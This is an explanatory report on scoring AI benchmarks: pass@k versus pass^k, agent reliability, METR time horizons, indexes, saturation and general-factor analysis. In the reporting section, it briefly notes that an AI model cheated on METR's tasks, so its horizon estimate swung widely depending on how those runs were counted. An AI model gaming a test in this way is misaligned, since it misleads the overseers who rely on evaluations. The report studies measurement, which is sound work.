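Leading models often do well on questions that can't have leaked. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after Anthropic had stopped collecting training data for Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 97.6% on the contest's six proof problems, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Three AI models graded the proofs. Two were Anthropic's own, but the third, from Google, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

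Memorised answers can't explain this score, so the model's peak in competition mathematics is real. Practice on decades of earlier olympiad problems probably contributed, as it does for human contestants. The result doesn't show how far the skill extends to other kinds of mathematics.

A fresh test in one subject doesn't remove doubts about tests in other subjects. *Section 6*, a summary of the system card's chapter on capabilities, notes that Anthropic left out MMMU-Pro, a test with many image-based questions, because it could not resolve concerns about contamination. Leaving out a doubtful score is better than printing it, but the profile then has one fewer measurement of how well the model handles images. A tester should replace such a test with new questions on the same ability, and use questions of similar age in every subject. Otherwise, a profile that combines new mathematics problems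 with old programming tasks will partly reflect how long each set has been public.

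## Best result or consistent result: scoring repeated attempts

Even on questions that can't have leaked, a model may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. Its score therefore depends on how the tester counts repeated attempts. Testers mainly use three measures:

- Average accuracy is the share of all attempts that succeed.
- pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.
- pass^k is the chance that all k attempts succeed.

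If every attempt independently succeeds with probability p, average accuracy is p and

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

pass^k = pᵏ

Suppose a model has a p of 0.95 in one domain and 0.70 in another, and makes five attempts at each task:

| Measure | First domain | Second domain | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 95% | 70% | 25 |
| pass@5 | over 99.99% | 99.8% | 0.2 |
| At least three of five correct | 99.9% | 83.7% | 16 |
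| pass^5 | 77.4% | 16.8% | 61 |

The model looks smooth on pass@5 and jagged on pass^5, although its behaviour is the same. Raising k from five to ten attempts also lowers pass^k in the first domain from 77.4% to 59.9%, so two models' scores are comparable only if k is the same.

### Why attempts are often not independent

A model that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again, because some tasks are harder for it than others. Suppose two models average 70%. One has a 70% chance of solving each task on any attempt, so its pass@5 is 99.8% and its pass^5 is 16.8%. The other always solves the same 70% of tasks and never solves the rest, so both of its scores are 70%. Extra attempts don't help the second model, but its users can learn which tasks to trust it with.

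Real models fall between these extremes. On METR's two-hour tasks, GPT-5 always solved a third and never solved another third. If it had a 50% chance of solving each of the remaining tasks, its pass@5 was about 66% and its pass^5 about 34%. Someone who knew only the 50% average and assumed the attempts were independent would have calculated a pass@5 of 97% and a pass^5 of 3%.

A tester therefore has to repeat each task instead of calculating pass^k from the average. If a model succeeds in c of n attempts at a task, the unbiased estimates for that task are

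pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With six successes in eight attempts, there are 56 ways to choose five attempts, and only 6 of them contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 10.7%. Raising the observed success rate of 75% to the fifth power would give 23.7%, which is too high on average. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks.

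### Customer service agents

pass@k came from programming, where automatic tests can pick out a correct program from many attempts. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for work in which an agent has to be right every time. Their agents handled requests from shop customers and airline passengers by looking up and changing records in a database, and had to follow the company's rules. Another language model played the customer. An attempt succeeded if the database ended in the correct state and the agent had given the customer all the required information.

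GPT-4o, the best model tested, succeeded in 61.2% of attempts at the 115 shop tasks, but its pass^8 was only about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have completed some tasks almost every time.

Some of this inconsistency came from the simulated customer, which phrased the same request differently each time and could make mistakes, such as accepting a product that did not match its instructions. Yao and colleagues argue that real customers make mistakes too and that agents should cope with them. That is reasonable for a test of customer service, but a low pass^8 here partly reflects how well the agent handles varied conversations.

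### Reliability of newer agents

Newer models succeed more often but are not much more consistent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They ran each task five times on two benchmarks, GAIA (165 tasks that involve web browsing and handling files) and the airline part of τ-bench. They used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24.

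The researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words where they could. Results still varied, partly because of tiny rounding differences that depend on how busy the servers are. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each run but took them in a different order. Rewording the instructions also changed some models' success rates considerably.

Overall reliability, a score that combines consistency with other properties, improved only slightly over the two years. It improved moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA. Removing the faulty airline tasks raised accuracy but did not reliably raise consistency, so they were not the main cause of the inconsistency.

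The way Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency explains some of the lag. For each task they calculate

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of the five attempts that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all attempts end the same way, 0.36 if one differs from the other four, and 0.04 if they split three to two. Consistent failure therefore counts as much as consistent success. A model that improves from no successes to three in five becomes more useful, but its consistency on that task falls from 1 to 0.04. This may be one reason why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different reason, which is that larger models know more ways to solve a task.

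*SEATauBench* (2026), a test of agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by average accuracy to avoid rewarding consistent failure. In the example with five attempts, this ratio is 0.81 in the first domain and 0.24 in the second.

### The 50% and 80% time horizons

METR calculates a model's time horizon, which measures task length in human working time, for both 50% and 80% success. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file as of October 2026:

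| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

The choice of success rate can change which model looks better. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is almost twice Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its 80% horizon is shorter. The estimates are too uncertain to show that the order reverses, since the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours.

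Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the ratio between them depends only on β, the steepness with which success falls as tasks get longer:

50% horizon / 80% horizon = 2^(ln 4 / β)

A β of 0.5 gives a ratio of 6.8. However, an 80% horizon does not measure consistency on individual tasks, because a model could reach 80% by always solving four-fifths of the tasks of that length and never solving the others.

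METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% to be worth automating, especially if mistakes have serious consequences and are hard to spot. Extending the fitted curves to 98% would give horizons of about one minute for Opus 4.6 and six and a half minutes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but these estimates are not reliable. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because it would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones could greatly change the result.

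The table also describes an older set of tasks. METR's November 2026 assessment, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### How steady progress can look like a leap

A long task is itself a series of attempts, one for each step. If a single mistake ruins the result, the formula pᴸ from the Tower of Hanoi example applies, and it is the same as the formula for pass^k. Suppose each new version of a model halves the error rate per step, and the task has 50 steps:

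| Version | Steps correct | Whole tasks correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 92% | 1.5% |
| 3 | 96% | 13% |
| 4 | 98% | 36% |
| 5 | 99% | 61% |

Someone who saw only the last column might think that the ability appeared suddenly around the third version. Researchers had described "emergent abilities", which small models seemed to lack and larger ones suddenly had. In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, by Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, argued that many of these reported leaps resulted from how the tests were scored. Over 92% of the claimed examples in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, used one of two all-or-nothing scores: whether the answer matched the target exactly, or whether the model gave the correct multiple-choice option the highest probability.

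Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored the same answers. On arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models improved abruptly with size when every digit had to be right, but smoothly when the score counted wrong tokens. Small models had also seemed to score zero partly because the tests had too few questions to detect rare successes. With more questions, all the models did better than chance.

They acknowledge that errors in successive tokens are not really independent. An agent may notice and fix a mistake, which makes long tasks easier than pᴸ implies, or one mistake may cause others. Scoring also does not explain every leap. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that were trained to add numbers and differed only in their random starting conditions. Their results fell into separate clusters even on a continuous measure of error. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside*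 (2026) concludes that the choice of measure explains only some reported leaps.

An all-or-nothing score can still be the right one. A program with one wrong line may be useless, so the rise from 13% to 61% in the table would matter greatly to users, but it wouldn't show that the model had suddenly acquired a new ability. All-or-nothing scoring can also distort comparisons between domains whose tasks differ in length. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time completes 90% of five-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks.

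### Who needs which measure

The best result matters most when one success is enough and a wrong answer is easy to recognise. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) gives the examples of a correct proof and a new drug with the desired properties. The same reasoning applies to misuse. If each attempt to break into a computer has a 2% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 98% chance of at least one success. A safety tester who reported only the 2% average would greatly understate the danger from an attacker who can keep trying.

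pass@k assumes that someone can identify the successful attempt. A mathematician with a proof checker can do this, but a patient who receives five different diagnoses cannot. Errors in the checker also accumulate. If a wrong answer has a 2% chance of passing the check, a model that always answers wrongly has an 87% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 attempts.

Consistency matters most when nobody reviews the work. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent with a 90% success rate may be useful as an assistant, because a person can catch its mistakes, but unacceptable if it acts alone. An agent that could predict when it was likely to fail would help, because it could pass those cases to a person. In their tests, newer models were generally better at predicting their failures on the airline tasks, but not on GAIA.

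Coey argues that the choice of measure also affects how people see progress. The best results keep improving, but every model still makes some basic mistakes, so people who focus on the worst results see little change. He warns that this focus is not always cautious, because by the time AI's worst performance matches humans' worst, its average will be far ahead of theirs. He is mainly comparing different tasks, but the warning also applies to repeated attempts. Low consistency is a good reason to supervise a model, but an inconsistent model may still be able to do something dangerous once.

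### People are inconsistent too

A person may also solve a problem one day and fail a similar one the next, so the human baseline needs the same scoring as the model. Suppose that half of the people in the baseline have an 80% chance of success on each attempt and the other half have a 90% chance, in both domains of the earlier example. Their average is 85%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With z-scores clipped at 3, the model's results are:

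| Model's score | People's score | z-score, first domain | z-score, second domain | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 2.00 | −3.00 | 2.50 |
| pass^5 | pass^5 | 2.39 | −2.21 | 2.30 |
| pass@5 | pass@5 | 1.06 | −3.00 | 2.03 |
| pass^5 | Average | −1.52 | −3.00 | 0.74 |
| pass@5 | Average | 3.00 | 2.95 | 0.02 |

When the model and people are scored the same way, all three measures show a peak and a gap, and J changes fairly little. The last two rows mistakenly score them differently, which hides most of the jaggedness. Comparing the model's pass^5 with people's average makes it look worse than people in both domains, while comparing its pass@5 with their average makes it look superhuman in both.

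The matched pass@5 comparison would be hard to carry out because the two groups of people differ by only 0.03 percentage points, and a real test would have too few tasks to measure such a small difference. Harder tasks or fewer attempts would work better. People also remember earlier attempts, so the tester should give both the people and the model several versions of each task instead of repeating the same one.

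METR's horizons also don't treat models and humans entirely alike. They include models' failures, but METR bases the length of a task on successful human attempts, partly because people often failed for reasons unrelated to its difficulty. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that taking failed human attempts into account would raise models' horizons by 28% to 47% but change the rate at which horizons double by less than 10%.

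### What to report

A reader can interpret a score from repeated attempts only if the tester reports:

- **The number of attempts.** This includes both k and the total number of attempts at each task. A model with a 90% chance of success per attempt will succeed six times out of six 53% of the time, so six successes do not prove that it is reliable. Ruling out a success rate below 99% with 95% confidence takes about 300 attempts without a failure.
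- **The selection method.** The tester should state whether the score counts any correct answer, the most common answer, the model's own choice or only a full set of successes. The rules also need to cover cheating. Metavert reports that METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those runs, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures reliable.
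- **The spread.** Success rates for each task show whether a model fails everywhere occasionally or always fails on the same tasks. The tester should also estimate how much the overall score would change in a new set of runs. *VitaBench* (2025), a test of agents on everyday tasks, did this by running 32 trials and checking how closely averages of smaller samples matched the full average.
- **The cost.** In the 2024 shop tests, GPT-4o cost $0.38 per attempt, or about $0.62 per success at its 61.2% success rate. Eight attempts at one task cost about $3. If a person has to find the correct result among the attempts, the cost of that person's time belongs in the total too.

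## Averages, indexes and tests at their ceiling

Even when every score in a profile is fair, combining them can hide what they show. Suppose people average 70% on a mathematics test and 70% on a test of reading diagrams, with a standard deviation of 10 points on each:

| Model | Mathematics | Diagrams | Average | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 50% | 70% | 2 |
| B | 50% | 90% | 70% | 2 |
| C | 70% | 70% | 70% | 0 |

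The average makes all three models look like a typical person. J, the spread of a model's z-scores, distinguishes C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from B, so someone choosing between A and B needs their individual scores.

### Uneven topics within a test

A score on a single test is also an average. If 70% of the questions in a science test are about biology, a model that answers 90% of those and 50% of the rest correctly scores 78%. If only 20% of the questions were about biology, the same model would score 58%.

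Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, looked for such imbalances in 19 multiple-choice tests, using 36 models. They grouped the questions that a model responded to in similar ways and measured its accuracy on each group. From this they calculated HARMONY, a number between 0 and 1 that is meant to be high when the groups are balanced and the model does about equally well on each. They found that biology questions dominate ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Removing very similar questions changed accuracy significantly on tests with low HARMONY, but not on those with high HARMONY.

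They also followed two small models through training. After an early dip, HARMONY rose steadily while average accuracy barely improved, so the average did not reflect a change in the models' profiles.

However, HARMONY does not measure how large the gaps are. If a model scores 90% and 50% on a test's two equally large topics, HARMONY is 1, its maximum, because both scores are equally far from the average. With three equal topics, scores of 90%, 70% and 50% give the same HARMONY (0.98) as scores of 75%, 70% and 65%, because the formula measures differences relative to their typical size. HARMONY can indicate that a test is unbalanced, but readers still need the score for each topic.

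### How two well-known indexes work

An index combines many tests into one number. The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, now in version 5.0, is a weighted average of nine tests:

| Category | Tests and their weights |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work (25%) | AA-Briefcase 15%, AutomationBench-AA 5%, GDP.pdf 5% |
| Coding (25%) | FrontierCode 2.0 15%, Terminal-Bench 4.0 10% |
| Science (25%) | Terminal-Bench-Science 15%, CritPt v2 10% |
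| General (25%) | AA-Omniscience 15%, HLE-Diamond 10% |

The index mainly covers English text. Artificial Analysis tests images, speech and other languages separately, so a model that misreads every picture of a clock may lose no points. The categories also overlap. Both Terminal-Bench tests require a model to use a computer's command line, so this one skill affects a quarter of the index under two headings.

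The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, does not use fixed weights. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, α sets how steeply scores rise with capability, and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's time-horizon formula. A computer program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, the index can compare two models that share no tests. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of tests at 41. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

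Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. Epoch AI also warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field.

The ECI's most important omission for studying jaggedness is human performance. D measures how hard a test is for AI models, so a test that every model fails gets a high D, even if people find it easy. Suppose such a test has a D of 170 and an α of 0.1. A model with an ECI of 150 should then score σ(−2), or 12%. If it does, nothing looks unusual, although people might score 95%. The ECI can therefore show that one model is weaker than others at something, but not that all models share a weakness.

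### What ten points are worth

Ten points on one test need not represent the same improvement as ten points on another. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a machine-learning test, with ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a steeper slope. A model whose ECI rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who compared the raw gains might conclude that the model's puzzle-solving had improved more than twice as much as its machine-learning skill.

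ECI points are not natural units either, because their size depends on the S-shaped curve that Epoch assumes for every test. Another curve would stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon, so steady gains in ECI corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

Z-scores solve only part of this problem. Suppose everyone can answer easy questions, half of people can also answer medium ones, and nobody can answer hard ones. A model that answers all three kinds scores 100% on each of these tests:

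| Easy, medium and hard questions | People's average | Standard deviation | Model's lead (points) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 40, 0 | 80% | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 20, 80, 0 | 60% | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| 40, 40, 20 | 60% | 20 | 40 | 2 |
| 20, 40, 40 | 40% | 20 | 60 | 3 |

Replacing easy questions with medium ones doubles the model's lead in points but leaves its z-score at 1, because medium questions also widen the spread of people's scores. Replacing easy questions with hard ones lowers people's average without changing their spread, so the z-score rises to 2 or 3, depending on how many hard questions the test's designer included. If the model's z-score on one other task is 0, J ranges from 0.5 to 1.5 across these versions of the test, although neither the model nor the people have changed.

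### Tests at their ceiling

A test is saturated when leading models score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. According to Epoch AI, tests tend to saturate within one to three years.

A maximum score also puts a limit on the z-score. With the human figures that Morris and colleagues used, the highest possible values are

AIME 2025: (15 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 2.50

ARC-AGI-1: (100 − 64.2) / 22.8 = 1.57

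A model with perfect scores on both tests has a J of (2.50 − 1.57) / 2 = 0.47, no matter how uneven its abilities are beyond the range of the tests. This value depends only on the human data. If harder tests could only raise the two z-scores, and the tester still clipped them at 3, the true J could be anywhere from 0 to 0.72.

Limited room for improvement can also affect a trend. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower J than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Morris and colleagues interpret to mean that visual reasoning improved more than mathematics. But the newer model lost about 58% fewer points in mathematics (0.75 instead of 1.80) and failed about 58% fewer puzzles (25% instead of 59%). By this measure, the two abilities improved about equally, and J fell because the older model had more room to improve on the puzzles.

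Saturation is common. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-based tests and found that 29 were highly saturated. They calculated a saturation index for each test:

S = exp(−(d / SE)²)

where d is the difference between the best and fifth-best models' scores, and SE is the statistical uncertainty of that difference. S is close to 1 when the difference is small compared with the uncertainty. A test counts as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7.

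"Nearly half" is a rough figure, because Akhtar and colleagues deliberately calculate S as if each test had only the square root of its actual number of questions. A test with 400 questions counts as having 20. If the best model scores 90% on it and the fifth-best 85%, S is 0.79. With all 400 questions, S would be 0.01. Using the full number of questions hardly changes how tests rank by saturation, but it lowers every value of S, so fewer tests would count as highly saturated. S can also be high when the leading models are all stuck at a similar low score, so a high value doesn't always mean that they have reached a test's ceiling.

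Of the tests over five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the past two years, but this difference could be due to chance. Keeping the questions private did not seem to reduce saturation, but only four of the 60 tests were private.

### Wrong answer keys and false ceilings

Wrong answer keys can put the ceiling below 100%. If a share e of the keys is wrong and a model's answers never match the wrong keys, a model with true accuracy p scores

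s = (1 − e) × p

If 5% of a test's answer keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 95%. On Humanity's Last Exam, where the organisers estimate that 15.4% of the answers are wrong, it would score about 85%. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems in 40 of the 60 tests they studied, although these problems include leaks and unbalanced content as well as wrong answers.

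A false ceiling can hide a model's remaining mistakes on easy questions. Suppose Model A would score 99% and Model B 97% on a correctly keyed test, but 5% of the answer keys are wrong. They score 94.1% and 92.2%. A reader who knows about the wrong keys might blame them for nearly all the missing points and consider the test solved. After experts correct the keys, the scores rise to 99% and 97%, showing that B fails three times as often as A. If people find these questions easy, B's failures may be a real gap that the wrong keys had hidden.

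Errors in the answer key can also create a false gap, but only if they affect the model and people differently. If people take the same faulty test, their average and standard deviation shrink in the same proportion as the model's score, so its z-score stays about the same. The z-score changes if the human baseline comes from a corrected version of the test. For example, if people average 97% on the corrected version with a standard deviation of 2 points, Model A's z-score should be 1, but its 94.1% on the faulty version gives −1.5.

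### Errors on the tasks people bring

A benchmark average can be accurate and still not match a user's experience. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, by the economist Joshua Gans, represents an AI model's knowledge as points scattered along a line of tasks. The AI model is reliable near a point and less reliable in the middle of a gap.

Gans compares the gaps to the spans of a bridge. If half the spans are 2 metres long and half are 8 metres, the average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge walks 80% of the distance on the long spans, so the average span they walk on, weighted by distance, is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. If the points are scattered at random, the average gap a user encounters is twice the overall average, and the expected error also doubles. Adding points shrinks all the gaps but doesn't change this ratio. Gans suggests this helps explain why surprising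 failures persist as benchmark scores improve.

The doubling applies only to a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, however many tasks fall within it. Real benchmarks sample questions, and if they sampled them at random from a user's own tasks, the benchmark average would match the user's experience. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026), another version of the paper, states more generally that an organisation does worse than the benchmark suggests when it mostly uses the model for tasks the model handles badly.

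Suppose a model makes errors in 2% of summaries, 4% of translations, 10% of spreadsheets and 24% of charts. A benchmark with equal numbers of each would have an error rate of 10%. The rate would be 17% for a company whose work is 60% charts, 20% spreadsheets and 10% each of summaries and translations, but 5.4% for one whose work is 60% summaries, 20% translations and 10% each of spreadsheets and charts. Users who learn where the model fails can lower their error rate by doing those tasks themselves.

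### Why indexes are still useful

Averaging reduces noise. If chance variation adds an independent error of about 3 points to each of the nine test scores in Artificial Analysis' index, the error in the weighted average is about 1.1 points. The ECI can also track progress after individual tests have saturated, because it includes both easy and hard tests.

The ECI also predicts other results well. Ho and colleagues used about 60% of the models in METR's data to relate ECI scores to the logarithm of the time horizon, then checked the prediction on the rest. ECI scores accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons. The 18 individual tests with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. Six of these tests did better than the ECI, but none of those six had results for more than 13 models.

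These results are partly due to comparing models released years apart. Epoch AI warns that such models will rank in the same order on almost any test, which raises the correlations between tests. The ECI's success at predicting time horizons is therefore better evidence that it can track long-term progress than that it can rank models released in the same month.

The publisher of an index should also show a profile by including the score on each test, the uncertainty of that score and the test's weight in the index. It should report scores at the ceiling as "at least" that value and estimate how many answer keys are wrong. Gans recommends reporting results by type of task, so that organisations can weight them according to their own work.

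Epoch AI publishes separate indexes for some fields. According to its *Domain-specific ECI*, these usually keep the difficulties and slopes from the general index but estimate each model's capability from tests in one field. Epoch's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Claude models score higher in software engineering than on the general index and lower in mathematics, although the difference in mathematics is within one point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. These figures compare Claude with other AI models, so calculating J would also require the average and standard deviation of people's scores on each test.

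## Whether one general ability explains the scores

Indexes can sum up a model in one number because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed the same pattern in people and proposed that a general intelligence, which he called g, explained it.

Many researchers have since looked for a general factor in AI, a single statistical dimension that accounts for most of the differences between models across many tests. They usually find one, but a strong general factor is compatible with any amount of jaggedness.

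### How factor analysis works

Researchers treat models as test-takers and benchmarks as tests:

1. They put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark.
2. They standardise each column, which means turning it into z-scores based on the models' own average and standard deviation, not people's.
3. They calculate the correlation between every pair of columns.
4. They find the weighted sum of the columns that accounts for as much of the variation in the table as possible. This is the first principal component.
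5. They check whether it accounts for more than the first component of random data would, then repeat the search for a second component that is uncorrelated with the first.

If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

With 12 benchmarks and a correlation of 0.73, the share is 75%. If the benchmarks were unrelated, it would be one-twelfth, or 8%.

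Factor analysis in the strict sense sets aside the variation peculiar to each benchmark and explains only the variation they share, called the common variance. A factor's share of common variance can't be compared directly with a share of total variance. It also depends on how many factors the researchers extract, since if they extract only one, its share is always 100%.

### A strong factor in most collections of tests

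Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, began with 3,862 models from the sharing platform Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 for tests of people. The general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. But it did not describe the scores well alone, so Ilić and Gignac had to add another factor for knowledge and reading.

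Other researchers found similar or larger shares in different samples. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed standard benchmarks before giving models its own psychological tests. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard from Artificial Analysis and counted each model's reasoning settings as separate configurations. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) used published scores for well-known models, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) used thousands of open models. The main exception is *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), which covers safety benchmarks.

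| Study | Models | Tests | Share of the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% of total variance |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% of total variance |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79.4% of total variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% of total variance |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | 72% of common variance |
| *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* | 134 | 8 | 47% of total variance |

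Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have specialised. On four benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for those released in the next six months, and then to 64%. But the 64% comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to test. When he randomly shuffled the scores of seven models on the same benchmarks, the share still reached 64% or more about one time in 20, and this would happen more often with four models.

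A fall from 92% to 77% between the first two periods is better supported, because it is based on five benchmarks and seven models in each period. Krakauer attributes it to real differences between models, arguing that release dates vary little within a period. However, the earlier period was about twice as long, so its models probably differed more in overall ability, which alone would raise its percentage. Zhu's figure of 79.4% for models available in July 2026 does not suggest a collapse, although it comes from different benchmarks.

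### Why a general factor does not rule out jaggedness

Suppose three models take two tests, on each of which people average 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 | Standardised among the models | z-scores against people | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 60% | −1.22 and −1.22 | −3 and 1 | 2 |
| B | 30% | 70% | 0 and 0 | −2 and 2 | 2 |
| C | 40% | 80% | 1.22 and 1.22 | −1 and 3 | 2 |

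Scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains 100% of the variation between the models. Yet every model scores far below people on the first test and above them on the second, and all three are equally jagged. Standardising the scores makes all three profiles look perfectly even because, like the ECI, it compares models only with one another.

Conversely, the tests can be negatively correlated even when each model is almost perfectly smooth. If the models had scored 49% and 51%, 50% and 50%, and 51% and 49% on the two tests, the correlation would be −1, but each model's J would be 0.1 or less.

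A simple formula separates the two questions. Write model i's z-score against people on test j as

zᵢⱼ = aⱼ + gᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here aⱼ is how far models in general are ahead of or behind people on test j, gᵢ is model i's general level, and eᵢⱼ is whatever is specific to model i on test j. In the table, a is −2 for the first test and 2 for the second, g is −1, 0 and 1 for the three models, and e is always zero.

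Standardising removes a, so factor analysis can only compare the spread of g with the spread of e. J measures the spread of a and e together, because g is the same on all of a model's tests and drops out. A strong general factor therefore shows that models have similar profiles, but those profiles may all be jagged in the same way.

Haznitrama and colleagues found a general factor in the benchmark scores of 156 models. They then gave three adapted psychological tests to only ten models and up to 11 people. The first was a set of Raven's matrices, in which the solver completes a pattern. The second required finding tokens hidden in boxes without reopening boxes already known to be empty, and the third required working out a sorting rule that changed without warning. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their average on 11 standard benchmarks, so models that did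 better on the benchmarks tended to do better on these tests too.

But the models did worse when the tests used pictures, while people did not. On the box task, GPT-5 scored 0.63 out of 1 with pictures alone and 0.99 when the same information also appeared as text. People who could see their earlier moves, as the models could, averaged 0.98. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the difficulty of the different versions of the tests matched their difficulty for people about as closely as people's results matched one another. For the other eight models, the correlation with people's results was close to zero or negative. These samples are small, and the general factor comes from a much larger set of models, but the results suggest that a general factor can coexist with a weakness that many models share.

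### What inflates the general factor

Newer models are better than older ones at almost everything, and this can create a general factor from unrelated abilities. Suppose that models released in the same year vary by a standard deviation of 5 points on each of 12 tests, with no correlation between the tests. If the average on every test rises by 10 points a year, then over three years of releases the correlation between any two tests is

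66.7 / (66.7 + 25) = 0.73

where 66.7 is the variance between years and 25 the variance within a year. The first component would account for 75% of the variation, although knowing that a model was good at one test for its year would say nothing about the others.

Researchers can correct for this by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what is left. In Krakauer's data, the correction lowers the first component's share from 90% to 77%. Zhu's first factor falls from 74.5% to 59.6% of common variance. The 95% interval for that 14.9-point drop runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a drop of 32.7, so the share may not have fallen at all. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24.1 points. The correction may also go too far, since release dates reflect better data and training methods as well as the passage of time.

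Model size has a similar effect. Ilić and Gignac found a rank correlation of 0.62 between the general factor and a model's number of parameters. When Kearns removed the part of the scores on 19 reasoning tasks that size could predict, the average correlation between the tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. This suggests that size explains part, but not all, of the general factor.

Kearns goes further and calls the dominant factor illusory, because a statistical model that includes size replaces that factor, which had a 72% share, with two that have 41% and 36%. But that model also stretches the scores near the top and bottom of each task's scale. When Kearns stretched the scores without including size, the shares were almost the same, at 41% and 37%. The stretching therefore split the factor, which is a reason not to read too much into any one percentage.

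Models are also alike because they share training data and ancestry. Most large models learn from overlapping collections of internet text. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) points out that many of the roughly 4,000 entries on a popular leaderboard of open models are modified copies of a few originals. Treating these entries as independent makes the results look more certain than they are and weights them towards the largest families of models.

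The choice of tests matters at least as much. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests came from one collection of multiple-choice questions, MMLU, and none measured spatial ability. They accept that this may have inflated their factor, but note that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate less strongly with each other than their tests do, at 0.55 to 0.60. Zhu left out the only benchmark with images because too few models had a score on it. According to Epoch AI, the median correlation is 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between those in different categories.

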